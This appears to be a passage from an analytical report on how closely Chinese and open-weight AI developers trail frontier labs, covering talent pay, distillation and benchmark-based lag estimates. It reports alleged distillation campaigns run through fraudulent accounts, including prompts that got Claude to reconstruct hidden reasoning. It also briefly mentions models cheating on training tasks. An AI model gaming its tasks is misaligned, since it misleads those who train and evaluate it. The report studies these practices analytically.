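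Pay for well-known researchers is in a different range. In April 2026 ByteDance hired Daya Guo from DeepSeek. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, cites a Chinese report that his pay could average 100 million yuan a year, or $14.7 million, depending on the value of his stock options. A junior researcher at DeepSeek earns 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, with 14 monthly payments a year:

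100 million ÷ (14 × 100,000) ≈ 70

100 million ÷ (14 × 50,000) ≈ 140

Guo's pay could therefore be 70 to 140 times a beginner's. ByteDance can hardly have wanted him for R1's published method, which its own researchers had already partly reproduced. It may have wanted his judgment about which experiments to run, which is tacit know-how. But he may also know about DeepSeek's unpublished results, have new ideas, or help attract other researchers. Hiring him also takes him away from a competitor. The salary doesn't show how much ByteDance would have paid for each of these.

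Pay can rise with the amount of compute that a person's decisions affect, even if that person's skill stays the same, so enormous pay does not imply an enormous advantage in skill. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, an engineer who makes its training 1 percent more efficient saves it $100 million a year. The same improvement would save a company with a $10 million budget only $100,000.

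Trade-secret cases show more specifically what companies fear losing. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 files about the chips in the company's AI data centers and the software that coordinates them. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage. Both cases concern withheld rather than tacit knowledge, because the companies had already written it down.

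Tacit know-how rarely appears in such filings because the law treats it differently from documents. California, where most of the large American AI companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. An engineer there can lawfully take years of experience to a rival, but not the former employer's files. The filings therefore describe stolen documents in detail but provide almost no evidence of how much unwritten skill leaves with departing staff.

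## Training on a rival model's outputs as a way round missing know-how

A company that can query a rival's model can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. This lets it benefit from the rival's skill without hiring the rival's staff or knowing how the rival made its model good at answering. A company that matches a new model within months may therefore have learned much less about training than the short lag suggests.

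### How distillation works

The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one the student. The imitator collects a large set of problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it. After discarding wrong or badly written answers, it fine-tunes the student to predict the rest, token by token. The loss for each token is:

loss = −ln(student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

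The loss is 2.3 if the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, and falls to 0.22 once training has raised the probability to 0.8.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes this everyday meaning of distillation from an older technical one, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens:

loss = −Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)

A student model trained on the teacher model's probabilities for each next word also learns which other words were likely. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal enough of these probabilities for this kind of training, so their rivals have to train on the text alone.

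### What a student gains

The clearest measurement comes from DeepSeek's own experiments, which used fine-tuning without reinforcement learning on several smaller open-weight models. The training set had 800,000 examples, most of them R1's solutions to reasoning problems. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek used R1's full next-token probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, which a rival could also do.

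One of the student models was Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model that DeepSeek also trained with reinforcement learning alone. The same engineers trained both versions from the same starting point, so comparing them isolates the value of a teacher model fairly well. All scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | 1.5B student | 32B, reinforcement learning only | 32B student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
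| AIME 2024, mathematics | 9.3 | 28.9 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 49.9 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 32.9 | 16.9 | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On AIME, learning from R1 closed most of the distance between the model trained by reinforcement learning and R1 itself:

(72.6 − 47.0) ÷ (79.8 − 47.0) ≈ 78 percent

The same calculation gives 66 percent for programming and 43 percent for science. The ByteDance and StepFun groups worked hard on their algorithms to reach about 50 percent on AIME with this base model. A team that could only run standard fine-tuning software would have scored more than 20 points higher by training on R1's answers.

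The gains can be uneven. The smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics test but much lower in science and programming. The AIME result alone would make the model seem far more capable than it is.

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from three closed models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 0.8 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. On MATH, a harder test, training on final answers alone gave 11.3 percent, and the worked solutions added at most five points. Training on summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than training on the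 full version. OpenAI's decision to show only summaries of o1's reasoning would therefore have made copying harder but not impossible.

Imitators tried to copy o1 soon after o1-preview came out in September 2024. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University dated that November. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. They warned that developers who relied too much on this method would come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

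### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a company reach a given level of performance with several times less compute. For the models distilled from R1, the estimated saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such a large difference between two tests, so it looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other methods contributed to that result, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

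One of these figures is a saving in text and the other is a saving in parameters. Epoch AI adds four caveats. Abilities are harder to transfer to smaller student models. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, particularly on factual recall. Leading companies could keep their best models to themselves. A company that wants a good reasoning model will probably still have to do its own reinforcement learning.

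Epoch AI thinks distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in compute but does not remove it. It still expects distillation to help lagging labs catch up more than copying methods or hiring people would, because methods and people also move from lagging labs to leading ones.

### Allegations and replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning around the time R1 came out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made more specific claims in February 2026 about three Chinese companies. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

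| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic reported that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which provides a substitute for the hidden original reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from partners, most of which outsiders can't check. Anthropic competes with all three companies and favors tighter controls on chip exports to China.

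Some independent evidence supports this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked leading models to guess which model had written a text. They mostly attributed text from MiniMax's M2.5, released in the month of Anthropic's accusation, to Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized early Kimi and Qwen models, from Moonshot and Alibaba, but mistook the newest ones for Claude or GPT. These results suggest that the companies trained on American models' text, whether collected directly or picked up from the web, though a model can learn a writing style without the abilities behind it.

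In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said it considerably shortened their timelines. They also called DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it left out the value of the distilled data.

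The advisory is weak evidence about the original R1. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Several of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they did not say so.

DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that some web pages in V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure it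 was true, but thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's method did not need OpenAI's examples. The replications don't prove that DeepSeek used none, but for judging know-how, it matters more whether the method works without them. The denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it does not contradict Anthropic's later claims.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an obvious interest. The official's government, for example, was pressing China on the issue. The AsiaOne article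 gives no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

### Why imitation is not enough

In the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the Olmo models, gives the main argument against a large effect. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers cannot replace them. A company therefore has to build the infrastructure and learn to run it, however many of a rival's answers it has collected.

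Long tasks show why a model's own attempts matter. Suppose a student has learned to make the right move 99 percent of the time. Its chance of getting through 100 moves without a mistake is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

A good teacher model makes few mistakes, so its outputs rarely show how to recover from one. When a student model trained on those outputs makes a mistake, it faces a situation it has never seen. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this point and adds that reinforcement learning does teach recovery, because it trains a model on the situations the model itself reaches. Distilled models can still score nearly as well on benchmarks without this ability, so published scores may not show the difference.

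A researcher at the AI company Zyphra agrees with Lambert in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, and the researcher says this data mostly gives reinforcement learning a good start. A company without a teacher model could sample many answers from its own model and keep the best, or pay human experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do. On this view, distillation mainly saves the cost of experts, and the hard parts are building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, grading its answers reliably and keeping training stable.

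The accused companies' training practices fit this account. Lambert lists three stages of reinforcement learning for Zhipu's GLM-5 (reasoning, work as an agent and general skills) and a combined text and image stage for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These companies have clearly learned to do this kind of training themselves, even if they started from Claude's answers.

But a rival's model can also help with the hard parts. Anthropic alleges that some companies used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers. Interconnects considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader during live training, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts. Generating tasks in advance would avoid this problem and save work on what the Zyphra researcher considers a main bottleneck.

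Lambert also calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they come to:

150,000 × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens

By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to turn ordinary Qwen models into good reasoners, so a small volume does not by itself make the effect negligible. Lambert's stronger argument is that much of the use was for grading and sensitive topics, and that a model that already reasons well has less to gain. For Moonshot and MiniMax he estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Distillation also takes some tacit know-how. Lambert calls using such data well a research problem, because a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse for no obvious reason.

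### How far to discount the lags

The possibility that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs only slightly weakens R1's four-month lag behind o1 as evidence about tacit know-how. DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning successfully on a small model released before o1, and other groups later reproduced the method on an open base model. Outputs from OpenAI's models on the web may have improved V3, but everyone else who trained on web data had access to them too.

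Small models trained on R1's answers, such as Open-R1's, should count for almost nothing as evidence of their developers' own know-how, because their scores mostly reflect DeepSeek's skill.

Lags in 2026 are the hardest to judge, especially in coding and tool use, which Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly targeted. Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough idea of the possible size of the effect. If the leaders' effective compute, meaning chips and better methods together, grows by a factor of g each year, a saving by a factor of s is worth:

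12 × ln(s) ÷ ln(g) months

If we assume, for illustration, a threefold saving and growth of fourfold to tenfold a year, the result is about 6 to 10 months. A company that appears four months behind might then be 10 to 14 months behind without a teacher. That is probably near the upper end of the plausible range, because it assumes that the saving applies to every ability and that compute is the company's only constraint. Lambert doubts that the effect would be easy to see in a time gap.

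Short lags are also possible without training on a rival's outputs. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company trained its reasoning model without distilling from other developers' models. In June 2026 the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on a software engineering test. The Zyphra researcher doubts that Microsoft removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its web text. Few companies also have Microsoft's money. Experienced developers use rivals' models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* discusses how Thinking Machines drew on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for Inkling. Some of Thinking Machines' speed may therefore be due to Moonshot rather than to what its founders had learned at OpenAI.

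Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories. If so, distillation mostly lets these companies do sooner what they could learn to do anyway. They must also still do most of pretraining themselves. Even 400 billion distilled tokens would be less than 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, and engineers cannot learn from a rival's answers how to keep thousands of chips running or rescue a diverging run. As evidence about tacit know-how, a lag in producing a strong base model should therefore be discounted much less than a lag in matching a rival's scores in mathematics or coding.

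## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, 2023 to 2026

Lags vary widely between individual models, so several groups have tried to estimate a typical lag. They compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls.

### Turning scores into months

The usual method takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high:

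lag = open-weight release date − date a closed model first reached that score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. On that date the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

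The estimated lag can change by far more than a month depending on which closed model is used for comparison. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's 2024 report used this pair and put open models about a year behind overall. But Raschka's method gives Llama 3.1 a lag of only 71 days, and on Epoch AI's later index it was level with the best closed model of the time. All three results can be right because closed models had improved little since GPT-4, so an open-weight model that passed GPT-4 had passed nearly every other model too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI had spent that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster.

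The 16-month gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 can describe the lag as of March 2023, counting forward from GPT-4's release, or as of July 2024, counting back from Llama 3.1's. For recent models we can only count back, because nobody knows yet when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one.

### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, across the score levels that open-weight models had reached since January 2023. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. By this rule DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, matched GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. For the average to be so much shorter, open-weight models must have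 reached most other levels much faster.

The May 2026 estimate covers only that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each one. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if the open-weight model had needed a higher score.

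The average vertical gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the gap is worth:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

This is closer to the strict estimate than to the published four months. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take 16 months. A lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even if the difference in ability stays the same.

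### Five lags for one model

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about 8 months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of about 2 months. Two other evaluations included the same model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another Artificial Analysis index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

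| Basis of comparison | V4 Pro's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | about 7 or more |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | about 8 |

CAISI's method comes from the scoring of exams. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results:

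chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 percent of the time. For GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead, the odds are:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5 to 1, or about 93 percent

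The results on individual tests show where V4 Pro fell behind. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Questions public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench, software | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
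| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | No | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro was nearly level on familiar mathematics and science tests but far behind on the two private ones. In a wider comparison, open-weight models also trailed by more on private benchmarks, with a lag around May 2026 of 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. These figures measure how long open-weight models took to match each score a closed model had reached, usually in steps of 5 percentage points.

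Developers may train their models toward public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training text. Either would make their models look better on public tests than on private ones. Epoch AI says this is one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. But the tests being private cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public test that DeepSeek had not included in its own report. The gap also varies by skill, and the private tests may happen to measure skills in which open-weight models are weaker.

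Private testing can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on GPUs it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

Government testers sometimes found shorter lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. AISI agreed about the short hacking tasks, but in the simulated network attack GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

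Other estimates for hacking are similar:

- The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of about 5.7 months. Lyptus Research measured it by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a person.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking in October 2026. The best open-weight model was then Zhipu's GLM-5.3.
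- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, and they describe similar kinds of ability rather than equal scores.

Assessments of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, varied even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. Raschka's general index put it 95 days behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Moonshot had clearly caught up in some skills but not others, so a single figure for Kimi K3's lag would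 mean little.

These estimates leave out closed models that their developers have not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, Llama 3.1 trailed it by about 23 months rather than 16. For a more recent Anthropic model, they assume a delay of about 114 days between training and release. Trailing developers also delay their releases, so adding the leader's full delay would overstate the gap.

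### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap reopens whenever a leading laboratory introduces a new kind of model, then closes as others work out the method. They tested models on benchmarks from each period and found that no open-weight model matched o1-preview until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. The four-month lag based on the original R1 may therefore be too short for reasoning in general. For models that work as agents, the first matches took 4.8 and 6 months. They conclude that the lag halves with each period, but they have only three periods, chose the starting models in hindsight, and the 6-month match took well over half of 8.5 months.

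AISI's measurements also show the gap in hacking narrowing, from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. In contrast, the comparison of 17 public and private benchmarks shows the gap at its smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and growing since. yaroslavvb finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek-V3's release in December 2024, less than four weeks before R1. One important release can change the gap by months, so a trend depends heavily on its start date.

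*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows the danger of extending such a trend. A straight line fitted in June to the gaps on one Artificial Analysis index reached zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

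Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September. It used METR's data on task length, meaning how long a task would take a person if the model can complete it half the time. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag implies that they can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also finds that task length doubles faster for open-weight models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but this forecast has the same weakness as the one for 3 December. On general tests, most estimates of the lag in 2026 are between about two and eight months, with no clear trend.

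### What a steady lag means

In April 2026 Epoch AI suggested that the lag has stayed roughly steady because the difference in compute has too. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A company with less compute can try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI judges each approach by whether it helps the company with less compute more than the one with more, since doubling the efficiency of both would leave the tenfold gap unchanged.

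It is unclear whether inventing better methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A compute shortage may encourage a company to take risks on efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, but testing ideas also takes compute, and some methods save more at larger scale. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed the modern language model, the scaling laws and reasoning models. Copying other companies helps, but probably not enough to replace ten times the compute. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a 10 percent rise in research spending by technologically similar firms raises a company's market value by only 2 to 3 percent. Epoch AI expects distillation to help more, though not enough to close a tenfold gap.

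Epoch AI offers this explanation tentatively. The gap in training compute has grown somewhat, and during the same period companies were developing reasoning methods, which brought unusually large gains. The best model is also not always the one with the most training compute. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap in ability may be widening.

A simple calculation suggests that compute is only part of the explanation. Suppose, as before, that the leaders' effective compute grows fourfold to tenfold a year. A company with a tenth as much would then trail by:

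12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 20 months, or 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(10) = 12 months

Most measured lags are much shorter. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index in January 2026, less than two points below OpenAI's GPT-5 from about six months earlier. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eleventh of the speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Followers evidently use compute well, helped by published methods and perhaps by distillation. This is hard to reconcile with a large shortage of skill at these companies, though high scores on public tests may exaggerate their success.

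MiniMax and Zhipu AI use most of their training compute for experiments rather than final runs. If they could learn everything they needed from papers and rivals' models, they could put most of it into the final run, as EleutherAI did with GPT-NeoX-20B. Copying has apparently not removed the need for trial and error. This split does not show how much of what they learn is tacit, because they may also run experiments to work out settings that other labs did not publish or to test new ideas. Leading laboratories also use most of their compute for experiments.

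A steady lag could also hide large differences in how long it takes to learn a method. Epoch AI mentions hearsay that Anthropic had reasoning models working within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic did not release one until February 2025, a month after R1. If the story is true, a laboratory with experience and plenty of compute learned the method very quickly, and its release date is a poor measure of how long that took.

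### Open-weight developers and outsiders

These estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but publishing a model's weights is weak evidence that a company is an outsider. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the Gemma series. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4, so Llama's 16-month lag cannot show how a developer with little compute would fare.

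Other followers keep their best models closed. Alibaba publishes many models but not always its strongest. Baidu switched to open-weight releases after R1, while Meta switched to a closed release with Muse Spark. Such decisions change the measured gap without changing what developers know about training. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Muse Spark, released 12 days earlier, scored 155.1, 2.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the gap between open-weight models and GPT-5.4 Pro would have been less than half as large.

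Closed developers can trail as well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, but still slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December, nearly three times the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. Google and Amazon have far more compute than Moonshot, so compute alone does not determine how close a company is to the frontier. Amazon may have started later, had other priorities or lacked experience with such models, but the lag does not show which.

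Many of the best open-weight models come from developers with long experience. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests the simplest explanation for Zhipu's success is that the company is very good at this work, having developed language models for longer than almost anyone in the industry. Its GLM series began at Tsinghua University in March 2021 and includes GLM-130B, which reached GPT-3's level in 2022. GLM-5.3's lag of a few months therefore shows how quickly an experienced developer can follow the frontier, but it doesn't show how long a newcomer would need.
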